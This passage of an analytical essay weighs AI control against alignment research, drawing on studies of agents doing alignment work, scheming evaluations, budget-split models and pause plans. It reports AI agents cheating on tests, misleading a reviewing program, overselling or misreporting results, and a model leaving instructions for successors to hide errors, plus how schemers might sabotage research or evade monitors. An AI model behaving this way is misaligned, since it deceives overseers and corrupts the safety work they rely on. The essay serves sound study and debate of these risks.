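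In another part of the study, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so the agents could do without human advice on how to raise the score. They still depended on human researchers, who had already chosen the failures, selected the benchmarks and written the rules.

A smaller trial was the most relevant to a chain of successors. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index of AI ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

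So a somewhat weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least against ten familiar failures. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit that the researchers used to compare the two versions, whereas Anthropic's own training had to serve many other purposes. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training for other tasks.

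### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that had no existing score (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The questions were central to two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in tables differ from the data a model learned from. The agents had to write a paper on each question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

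This arrangement meant that the agents could not find the answers online and that the reviewers knew the question extremely well. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own use of AI models, and further money for computing. People stepped in to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the necessary engineering. They found and read earlier papers, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the ones the human teams started with. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

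Both agents gave up their most promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on tables tried several ways to detect a change in the data, failed, and then argued that no method of that type could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". In alignment, a company would make the same leap if it concluded that its AI is safe because a few attempts to provoke misbehaviour had failed.

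The agents also had AI reviewers, which criticised many of the same faults as the human experts. One of these reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but did not start again with a better approach. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the trial cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Developers could train agents to satisfy these reviewers, but that would reward any error the reviewers overlooked, as training on human approval does.

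The experts saw at once that the work was poor, so neither paper was the convincing but wrong research that worries Wentworth. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a claim look better. However, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. A company that asks an AI to solve a new alignment problem will have no reviewer who already knows a good answer.

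The study tested only two questions, a small sample, and only the one about personalities is close to alignment research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run it, and saw most of the same failures. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for this purpose. The result applies to the AIs of mid-2026 and could soon be out of date, and the researchers plan further trials with newer systems.

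### Whether AIs report their own failures honestly

Reviewers can save a lot of time if an AI tells them where its work is weak. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that, in his experience, current AIs often oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and say they have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and on tasks whose results a program can't easily check. Difficult alignment research often has all three features.

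These are one researcher's observations, and he does not claim that the AIs are secretly plotting. In a comment on the essay, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" objected to its general mood but did not dispute its specific claims.

Measured rates of dishonesty vary widely with the task. The 45% rate of attempted cheating that Bowkis and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.7 came from impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues, who used the later Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent tried to resubmit the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals.

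The much lower rate doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more honest than Opus 4.7, since Opus 4.8's tasks were possible and it had to get each method approved before running it. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the researchers' monitoring caught. Opus 4.8 itself confirmed the suspected cases, and a model might overlook the kinds of cheating it is prone to. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

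Other AIs can still help catch ordinary mistakes. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times. The agent in charge, which had explicit instructions to double-check their work, caught the error each time.

Mathematics offers much better protection. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its AI models, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They only have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

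Alignment researchers can use the same method when their question is mathematical. But a proof that a training method is safe under certain assumptions does not show that those assumptions hold for a real AI.

### Whether a better score means a safer successor

The two Anthropic studies tested whether agents could improve a measure that people had chosen. The results give good reason to expect more such progress, some of which could make models safer. Neither study tested whether the measure would still track alignment in a much more capable AI with a real opportunity to cause harm.

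A more capable model might score better on an audit for deception only because it is better at recognising audits. In their trials on larger models, including the early Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on a measure of that awareness, which could also fail if a model hides that it has noticed the test.

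Some dangerous behaviour may have no benchmark because it is too rare or too minor in present models for anyone to have built a test, and it might become serious only in a successor. Chen and colleagues suggest training AIs to predict such failures from the history of earlier models, but those predictions would be hard to check before the successor exists.

Good tests could also take much longer than those in these trials. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. In their study, five agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and training took about half an hour each time. If every test took three days and each agent ran one test at a time, the same search would take about three months. Research on making AI more capable gets faster feedback, so alignment could fall behind even if the agents were equally good at both kinds of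 research.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment to test how well reviewers catch errors in alignment research. One team would tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of alignment papers, and another would use AI help to find them. Because the first team would know where the errors are, it could measure how many survive each kind of review. The experiment could show that a review method is bad, but good results would be less conclusive, because planted errors may be easier to find than errors that remain after an AI has been trained at length to satisfy reviewers.

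## How much of the total danger control addresses

The agents in these trials failed mostly by judging evidence badly or taking shortcuts. John Wentworth expects early transformative AI to fail in similar ways. He therefore thinks control research, which guards against scheming, addresses only a small part of the danger.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth wrote that he had heard many researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% to 20% because they thought an early AI was about that likely to scheme and succeed. He considered the range "pretty sensible" for that event, but thought the researchers had overlooked most of the danger. He expected it to come from stronger AIs that people would build later, after slop had convinced them that they knew how to align a superintelligence.

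A 10% risk of catastrophe from early scheming would deserve a great deal of work by any ordinary standard. Wentworth argues that the later risk deserves much more, so his argument depends on the size of both risks.

### What Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about

Shlegeris replied that control's limitations did not justify giving it less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thought it was common sense that stopping early scheming AIs would reduce the risk under a wide range of assumptions, and that sceptics had to show why people should ignore deliberate harm by early AIs.

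He wrote that quantifying the benefit would require detailed forecasts, for example of whether escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

This is a good argument for putting some effort into control, but it doesn't show that the right share is 20% rather than 5%. Many other kinds of safety research would also help under most assumptions. Wentworth's essay has a similar gap. He thinks catastrophe is very likely if people build a superintelligence without solving alignment, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so.

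Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and then said little more than that scheming seemed important. Wentworth admitted that he had not argued strongly against that belief either. They still disagreed about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix compared with other problems.

Control would matter less if AIs rarely schemed, or if scheming were common but easy to detect and train away. Wentworth expected one of these to be true, while Shlegeris expected neither. Wentworth was content to leave the disagreement unresolved.

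### Two phases that people have to survive

One commenter liked Wentworth's division between early AI and superintelligence and added invented numbers to it. They assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe in the early phase and a 99% risk in the later one. Humanity's chance of surviving both would then be 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%.

The commenter then supposed that an extra billion dollars for control would cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, and that the same amount for alignment would cut the later risk from 99% to 98%. Although the first cut is five percentage points and the second is one, each roughly doubles the odds of surviving its phase. The early odds rise from 9:1 to 19:1, and the later odds from 1:99 to about 1:49.

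| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 9 in a thousand |
| A billion dollars on control | 5% | 99% | 9.5 in a thousand |
| A billion dollars on alignment | 10% | 98% | 18 in a thousand |
| A billion dollars on each | 5% | 98% | 19 in a thousand |

Spending on alignment gains 18 times as much as spending the same amount on control. The commenter still reached the opposite conclusion from Wentworth, that people should fund both, because a 0.05% chance of saving humanity is worth far more than a billion dollars.

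That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks control is worthless, but the choice looks different if money or researchers are scarce. On the commenter's assumptions, the next billion dollars should go to whichever phase has the higher remaining risk. All new money would then go to alignment until the later risk had also fallen to 10%, which would take about $10 billion.

### Dividing a limited budget

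The commenter's assumption that every billion doubles the odds is generous, because the first researchers in a field usually make the easiest discoveries. A more realistic assumption is that each doubling of spending improves the odds by the same factor. Nobody in the thread calculated the best split on this basis, though the calculation is short.

The two phases carry risks r₁ and r₂ and receive spending x₁ and x₂. The chance of surviving a phase is s = 1 − r, so the log-odds of survival are ln(s/r). These log-odds are assumed to rise in proportion to the logarithm of spending, at the same rate k in both phases.

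A small rise in the log-odds increases ln s by r times that rise. An extra dollar spent on a phase therefore increases the logarithm of overall survival by kr/x. Nobody can improve the split by moving money once this gain is the same in both phases, which happens when

x₁/x₂ = r₁/r₂.

The best split of effort is therefore proportional to the risk that remains in each phase after that effort. If the remaining risk is 10% in the phase control addresses and 99% in the other, control should get 10/109 of the effort, or about 9%. If the risks are 10% and 40%, it should get 10/50, or 20%.

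Two people who agree about the risk of early scheming could still want to give control very different shares because they disagree about superintelligence. Shlegeris's figure of 20% fits an early risk of 10% and a later risk of about 40%. Someone who accepts the same early risk but thinks superintelligence will almost certainly be fatal would choose about 9%.

Greater pessimism about superintelligence cannot lower control's share much further, since the later risk cannot exceed 100%. To argue for a much smaller share, Wentworth would need a smaller early risk, which is the chance that early AIs scheme multiplied by the chance that their scheming succeeds. For example, a 20% chance of scheming and a 50% chance of success give a 10% risk. If the chance of scheming were 2%, the early risk would be 1% and control's share would fall to about 1%.

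### If control is easier than alignment

The calculation assumes the two kinds of research are equally tractable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control is much more tractable, at least against scheming. If the same percentage increase in spending improved the early log-odds three times as much as the later ones, control's share would rise considerably. The table uses the bottom, middle and top of the 2% to 20% range that Wentworth found sensible.

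| Early risk | Later risk | Control's share if both are equally tractable | Control's share if control is three times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 99% | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 99% | 17% | 38% |
| 2% | 40% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 43% |
| 20% | 40% | 33% | 60% |

With risks of 10% and 99%, control would have to be about two and a half times as tractable as alignment to justify a 20% share. If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right, that is a modest advantage, but nobody has measured it, and they are judging their own field.

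The calculation also attributes all progress against early scheming to control. Alignment work can reduce that risk too, because a schemer can cause a catastrophe only if developers have failed at both alignment and control. This lowers control's share somewhat, as does spending on other kinds of safety work.

### If early sabotage ruins the later phase

Multiplying the two chances of survival assumes that what happens in the early phase doesn't affect the later one. But scheming AIs could leave everyone alive in the early phase and quietly corrupt the research that people will rely on to align a superintelligence, and people would then lose their chance of surviving the later phase.

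Suppose the early risk is 10% and the later risk is 40%, so people have a 54% chance of surviving both. Suppose also that half of the later risk comes from sabotage. Then, if people survive the early phase, there is a 20% chance that schemers have ruined the research and, if they haven't, a 25% chance that it fails for other reasons. The overall chance of survival is still 54% (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75).

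However, control's share of the best split rises from 20% to about 53%, because control now guards against both the early catastrophe and the sabotage, which together carry a 28% risk, while the other research addresses a 25% risk. If the later risk were 99%, the same 20% chance of sabotage would raise control's share from 9% to only about 22%, because almost all the danger would remain even without sabotage.

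People disagree about how likely schemers are to damage alignment research in particular. One participant in the thread expected them to hold back more on safety research than on capabilities research. That would support Shlegeris's side of the argument, but another participant was unsure. A superintelligence might be as dangerous to the earlier AIs as to people, so they would have a reason to want it aligned, at least with themselves. A commenter also pointed out that poor work is harder to hide in capabilities research, because it has clearer measures of success.

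Control could also increase the later risk by preventing warning shots, as Kulveit argues. If so, the share of the total danger that control addresses should be smaller than these calculations suggest.

### Slop and the scope of control

In the two-phase model, slop belongs to the later risk, even though early AIs produce it, because the catastrophe comes from the superintelligence that people build afterwards. This is why Wentworth thinks control has so little effect. One commenter suggested that early AIs might do a large part of all safety research, which would make it especially valuable to get usable work from them. Wentworth replied that even then, current control research would have little value if the AIs' research failed because of slop rather than scheming.

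Another participant answered that slop is probably much harder to eliminate if the AIs are also scheming. Researchers can use an honest AI's explanations to improve its work, and they can expect their fixes to last. A schemer could give misleading explanations or perform well only while people were studying it. Wentworth did not dispute that the combination would be worse, but he thought early AIs were unlikely to scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main difficulty. He wrote that if slop and scheming both stayed at about their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AIs for alignment.

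In a further comment, someone who largely accepts Wentworth's ranking granted that control might be only a fifth to a tenth as important as dealing with slop, but argued that people still have to solve both to get careful, useful research from slightly superhuman AIs. If effort were split between the two in that proportion, control would get 9% to 17%. The weights are guesses, but the resulting shares are close to those in the simple model.

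Control may also cover dangers other than scheming. In *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats*, Clymer points out that an AI might behave like a schemer only some of the time, or acquire harmful goals because somebody tampered with its training data. He proposes that control evaluations should limit the damage from the worst behaviour an AI could show in use, whatever caused it. Shlegeris agreed in the thread that control would deal with some non-scheming threats as a special case. Another commenter noted that control could also make it harder for people who want to use an AI as a weapon to obtain one.

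With these additions, control can reduce more early risk, but they mostly concern harmful actions, while slop is bad research. Methods that get good research from an AI trying to sabotage it might also help against honest errors. Shlegeris expects the right methods to differ somewhat depending on whether the AI is scheming, and he wants researchers to study the two cases separately.

### Whether current models scheme

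All these shares depend heavily on how likely early AIs are to scheme. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, showed that leading models could scheme in controlled settings. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported further tests by OpenAI and Apollo, which found behaviour "consistent with scheming" in models across the industry.

The joint study counted covert actions, such as lying or strategically leaving out important information, in more than 180 scenarios that lasted perhaps five to ten steps. It did not measure long-term plots. In a talk about the study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, one of the researchers explained that the models of the time could not carry out coherent plans of that kind. The researchers then trained models to reason about safety principles before acting. In one model, the rate of covert actions fell from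 about 13% to 0.4%, according to Infobae's *El día en que la IA descubra que mentir es útil* (2026).

A 0.4% rate of covert actions doesn't mean the model has a 0.4% chance of being a schemer. A model without long-term aims might lie to complete a task, while a competent schemer might behave perfectly in every test. Models in the study also took fewer covert actions when they suspected they were being tested, so a low rate may be due more to the test than to the model's usual behavior.

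Other researchers have found that models act about the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use. But *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* questions whether that result is reliable, because the tools for detecting what a model believes performed so badly. It advises against reporting a single rate of scheming on its own. The cheap automated measures make errors that do not average out, and researchers notice them only by reading what the models did.

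Results for newer models are mixed. In July 2026, Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, according to its *Scheming research* page. This is reassuring only to the extent that those older models were safe. OpenAI found that during training, the same model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to the UA.News article *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is closer to what control researchers fear than a single lie would be, because it could affect later models.

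Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more explicitly that severe, undetected misalignment throughout one of its own models is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons, including Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. No reason alone supported more than "unlikely", and two supported only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on the reasons being reasonably independent. All four could be wrong together if, for example, models are better at recognising tests than Anthropic believes, which the report lists among its limitations.

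In the same report, Anthropic judged its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment throughout a model. By Anthropic's own account, then, its safety currently depends more on its models not being schemers than on its ability to contain schemers.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report. The company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In late September it kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit. Anthropic acknowledged in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)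 that its alignment testing "still has limits".

Ordinary cheating is much more common than anything that looks like a long-term plan. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them sometimes broke the rules. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum rates, since the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases. When asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, but the institute did not conclude that they intended to deceive anyone.

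It also warned that cheating would be especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research, as National Law Review reported in *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They "Cheat"*. This supports Wentworth's view that research can go badly wrong even when no AI is scheming.

Cheating did not clearly increase with capability in the institute's tests, and how developers had trained a model seemed to matter a great deal. Rates differ even more on CheatBench, a set of tests from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. If scheming also varies this much with training, developers may be able to fix it, as Wentworth expects. But Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, warns that developers may accidentally train models to hide from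 monitors, in which case a lower measured rate could be a bad sign.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected reports of AI misbehaviour for five months and found that credible scheming-related incidents increased 4.9-fold. Online discussion of scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so extra attention probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The centre found no catastrophic cases, according to a SoylentNews summary, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*. But people may have given AI agents many more tasks during those months, and a count of incidents cannot show whether each task became riskier.

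This evidence about present models fits Wentworth's ranking better than Shlegeris's fears, but their disagreement is about early transformative AI. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was still far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. A more capable successor might have more reason to scheme and be better at hiding it.

Apollo has changed its research for this reason. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it wrote that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now prioritises studying how behaviour changes as models become more aware of their situation and train on longer tasks. Its two central questions, almost the same ones that Wentworth and Shlegeris left open, are whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those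 preferences will fail.

Apollo also plans to look for evidence earlier in development. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting alignment or control, and whether models attempt this when OpenAI uses them internally. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, though it can limit how much of the evidence Apollo publishes.

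## Whether the time gained goes to alignment

Control's advocates say it gives researchers time to align a superintelligence. Even if control stops every early AI from causing a catastrophe, that time is useful only if researchers finish before somebody builds one. AI companies can use the same controlled AIs to build a superintelligence sooner.

### What "buying time" means

In the most literal sense, control gains time by delaying a catastrophe. Suppose a scheming AI would have seized power next year, and control stops it. People can then keep working on alignment. But control hasn't postponed superintelligence, so if developers were going to build it three years after the prevented takeover, people have gained at most three years.

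People also use the phrase when control supplies research labour. If controlled AIs do ten years' worth of alignment research in one year, researchers get more done before the deadline, but the deadline stays the same, or comes sooner if the AIs also help make their successors more capable.

Control can also make it politically easier to delay. A company that can safely get a lot of work from its current AIs has less reason to hurry towards stronger ones. Greenblatt's plan for reaching trustworthy successors includes using huge amounts of AI labour to gain time. For example, AIs could help demonstrate dangers so that companies and governments become more willing to coordinate, though this gains time only if some developer then slows down.

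### If AI speeds up both kinds of research

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, whom another participant called Lucius, objected that people would use controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence just as much as work on alignment. Suppose AIs make science in general ten times faster. If only capabilities researchers used them, alignment would fall much further behind. Alignment researchers can avoid that by using the AIs too, but this doesn't close the existing gap.

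Some invented numbers make the objection clearer. Suppose that at today's pace, alignment needs another 20 years of work and superintelligence needs 5. Developers would have to pause for 15 years for alignment to catch up. If AIs speed up both kinds of research tenfold, alignment takes 2 years and superintelligence takes six months. Superintelligence still arrives first, but the pause needed shrinks to 1.5 years.

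Without a pause, alignment has to speed up more than capabilities. If AIs make alignment research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, alignment finishes first only when

20/a < 5/c, or a > 4c.

So if capabilities research becomes ten times faster, alignment research has to become more than 40 times faster.

The condition becomes stricter if the AIs start helping later. Suppose both fields continue at today's pace for two years before any speed-up. At that pace, alignment then has 18 years of work left and superintelligence has 3, so alignment has to speed up more than six times as much as capabilities to finish first. If the speed-up starts after four years, the factor is 16. If both speed up tenfold, the pause needed is still 1.5 years, because alignment still has 15 more years of work left than superintelligence.

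Shlegeris replied to the same objection in the thread. He called it a general argument against anything that gives AI developers more options at this stage, though he added that this did not make it wrong. He still thought developing methods that let people get more use out of AI for a given level of safety was a good bet. Someone arguing the objector's side similarly observed that the argument counts against most alignment plans that don't include getting a pause.

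Lucius said he would feel better about control if its advocates stated clearly that their strategy included somehow pausing the development of superintelligence. One of Redwood's authors replied that they had never recommended control without other measures. In their 2024 essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested that the public consider asking companies to ensure control and avoid building wildly superintelligent AI. They also thought that the requirements for effective control could become a goal of regulation or international agreement.

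Another participant supported a pause and said that controlled AIs would probably be useful during it too. The example supports this. A pause without AI help would have to last 15 years, far longer than most governments or companies could be expected to hold back. With a tenfold speed-up, it would have to last 1.5 years. Control is therefore more valuable if people can arrange a short pause but not a long one. If they can't arrange any pause, an equal speed-up leads to the same result sooner.

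Lucius also had a moral reason for wanting to know whether control would be enough. He feared that getting work out of large numbers of misaligned AIs would require a vast apparatus of surveillance and enslavement. He would in principle accept some of this in a desperate situation, but not if it wasn't going to save the world. The Redwood author sympathised, but thought the techniques they had in mind were morally troubling only if it is bad to frustrate an AI's wish to take over. The author also wanted people to learn what AIs prefer and to satisfy those preferences where possible, for instance by preserving the AIs so they can be compensated later.

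### If scheming AIs hold back on alignment

The main reply to the objection is that scheming AIs might sabotage or hold back alignment research more than capabilities research. Control would then speed up alignment more than capabilities, because it would recover the withheld work. One participant in the thread argued more generally that getting useful work out of schemers advances superintelligence research only as far as they would otherwise have sabotaged it.

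Suppose that AIs working honestly would speed up either field tenfold, and that schemers who hold back would speed it up only twofold. Suppose also, generously, that control recovers everything the schemers withhold.

| Situation | Alignment finished after | Superintelligence possible after | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 20 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Schemers hold back on alignment only | 10 years | 6 months | 9.5 years |
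| Schemers hold back on both | 10 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Schemers hold back on capabilities only | 2 years | 2.5 years | None |
| Control recovers all the withheld work | 2 years | 6 months | 1.5 years |

In the case the reply describes, the schemers hold back only on alignment, so control shortens the necessary pause by eight years without bringing superintelligence any closer. Even then, alignment still needs a pause to finish first, because control only restores the equal speed-up that Lucius was worried about.

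If schemers hold back on both alignment and capabilities research, control still shortens the pause needed, but superintelligence becomes possible two years sooner. If they hold back only on capabilities, control does harm in this example, because without it alignment research would have finished half a year before superintelligence.

Schemers might behave in that last way if they fear their own successors. They may want to slow the development of superintelligence unless they have a plan to align it with themselves or bargain with it. But they may sabotage alignment research because bad work is easier to hide there.

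Much also depends on what companies would do with schemers they couldn't control. The objector under Shlegeris's comment described a world in which scheming obviously stops early AIs from being useful for research. That would be a commercial problem for companies, and solving it would give them a stronger incentive to build smarter AIs. This corresponds to moving from the first row of the table to the last. The pause needed falls from 15 years to 1.5, but superintelligence becomes possible four and a half years earlier. Whether people are better off depends on whether they would have used those years to agree on a pause.

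### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the race as a competition between two feedback loops. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable AIs help developers build even more capable ones. In the AI safety feedback loop, people safely use more capable AIs to get better at handling the next ones.

The safety loop also requires that people have safe access to the AIs. Control is one way to provide that access at first. The capabilities loop can run whether or not anyone has made the AIs safe, as long as they do useful work and don't cause a catastrophe. In Carlsmith's most frightening scenarios, the capabilities loop takes off and the safety loop does not.

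A commenter on Carlsmith's essay feared that however hard people worked on automating alignment research, capabilities research might be easier to automate because its results are easier to measure. Developers can ultimately judge those results by the revenue from AI, or later by worldwide production of chips and electricity. If this is right, the example is too optimistic in assuming that both fields speed up tenfold. Slop is another reason to expect alignment to speed up less.

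A shortage of computing power, however, may slow capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities work often requires more of it. Suppose this limits capabilities research to a fivefold speed-up while alignment research speeds up twentyfold. In the example, both would then take exactly a year, so even a fairly large advantage in speed-up for alignment would only produce a tie.

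Carlsmith still calls capability restraint, which means slowing, pausing or forgoing the development of more capable AI, "extremely important". He worries that people will struggle to achieve large amounts of it, such as a long global pause. That is also why he puts so much weight on automating alignment research, which could make a smaller amount of restraint go further. He doesn't think automation removes the need for restraint. People could build an alignment MVP and still fail because they had too little time to use it or gave it too little computing power, staff and money. He has no clever answer to these failures beyond doing the work and making time for it. He also lists distraction from capability restraint among the practical risks of using AI for safety.

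### Whether companies would assign their AIs to alignment

Control does not oblige a company to use its AIs for safety. One critic of plans to automate alignment research doubts that companies will do so, because most of the human researchers they already employ work on making AI more capable. The critic asks why, if it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it doesn't make sense to put most human researchers on it now.

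The critic expects companies to divide AI labour much as they divide human labour. A company with a human-level AI will probably have a rival a few months behind, and it can always say that it must keep advancing to stay ahead. Companies might answer that present AIs are far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when the danger is near. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies were already more careful. The critic guesses that if companies carry out their plans as they usually describe them, the chance that everyone dies is greater than 50%. This guess is based on several problems with the plans, including the difficulty of checking the AIs' work.

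One person replied that companies might not have to change how they divide their resources. If a company spends 5% on alignment now and 5% when it has human-level AIs, its alignment workforce will become much more powerful as the problem becomes harder. Whether that is enough depends on how difficult alignment is compared with capabilities. The same person also thought that spending more would keep improving the chance of success.

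In the 20-year and 5-year example, keeping alignment's share of research labour constant is not enough, because both fields would speed up equally. If the speed of research is proportional to the labour devoted to it, the ratio of alignment labour to capabilities labour must more than quadruple. A company that devotes 5% of its research labour to alignment and 95% to capabilities would have to raise alignment's share above 17%, a large increase that would still leave far more labour on capabilities.

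The required change is much larger if extra researchers bring diminishing returns. If a field needs four times as much labour to go twice as fast, the ratio of alignment labour to capabilities labour would have to rise more than 16-fold, and the company would have to raise alignment's share from 5% to about 46%. Thousands of copies of one AI may well bring diminishing returns, since they tend to try the same ideas, and that would make the critic's doubt more serious.

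A company could also use its AIs mainly for capabilities at first and plan to turn to safety later. Redwood Research recommends something like this for Magma, an imaginary company trying to minimise extreme risks. Until AI has sped up its software research more than about threefold, Magma should scale up capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation, which means raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AIs, and preparing extreme security. After that, it might continue with automated safety work or seek a long, coordinated pause. The plan is reasonable for a company with Magma's motives, but its first stage would look much like racing to outsiders.

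### How plans depend on the delay available

What people should try to do with controlled AIs also depends on how much delay they can expect. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work during a slow, supervised increase in AI capability. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then quickly hands the work to AIs, perhaps in a makeshift way.

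Plan D assumes very little support even inside the company. A small team with limited computing power for reducing the risk tries to get research out of the AIs and prepare a hand-off that could plausibly be safe. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort, so the priority is to increase political will.

In the race example, if both fields speed up by the same factor s, the pause needed is 15/s years. The table gives the smallest speed-up at which each plan's delay would be long enough, assuming the delay stops capabilities research completely and alignment research continues at full speed.

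| Plan | Delay | Smallest sufficient speed-up of both fields |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 1.5 times |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 15 to 5 times |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 90 to 20 times |

With a tenfold speed-up, Plan A leaves plenty of time, Plan B may or may not leave enough, and Plan C leaves too little. A company's lead may also be shorter than it looks. If rivals also speed up tenfold, they can do work that would take nine months at today's pace in less than a month.

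The example's 20 years may be too many if people only need to build trustworthy successors. Suppose that takes six years of work at today's pace. With a tenfold speed-up, people would need to pause for about five weeks before handing over the work, which fits easily within Plan C. But the successors would still need time to finish aligning a superintelligence, and somebody would have to stop others from building one in the meantime.

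Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's estimates, and they don't isolate the effect of time, since a world with the political will for Plan A's ten-year delay would probably also spend more on safety and take more care. He nevertheless thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Under those plans, control also has to make up for a very short delay.

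People disagree about how much even a long delay would help. Supporters of a slow, supervised take-off tend to expect a fairly good outcome if humanity makes a reasonable effort. Sceptics expect a bad outcome by default, because people keep overlooking the hard parts of alignment or not caring about them. If the sceptics are right, neither ten years nor a hundredfold speed-up would be enough unless people used them differently.

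A company with only a few months to spare also has to choose when to use them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing as soon as a company might be unable to control anything smarter. Developing more capable AI first probably adds a substantial risk of takeover before the pause. But for Plan C, the roadmap concludes that the company can probably minimise overall risk by accepting some loss-of-control risk earlier, to have more time to make the hand-off safe. On this view, a plan that aims at a safe hand-off can still deliberately go beyond what control can guarantee.

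Deciding when the whole world should pause involves a similar trade-off. A one-year pause today would give alignment researchers a year of work at today's pace, while the same pause once research is ten times faster would give them ten years' worth. The danger would probably also be easier to demonstrate by then. But more companies would be close to building a superintelligence, and they would have more to gain by continuing.

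### Anthropic's figures and its call for a pause option

By 2026, AI was doing a large part of the programming at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures, but either would mean that people write little of the company's code.

These figures don't show how much faster research has become. If programming were half of a researcher's work and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would finish projects only twice as fast. The figures also don't show what share of the code was for safety, and the race depends more on that share than on the total amount of code.

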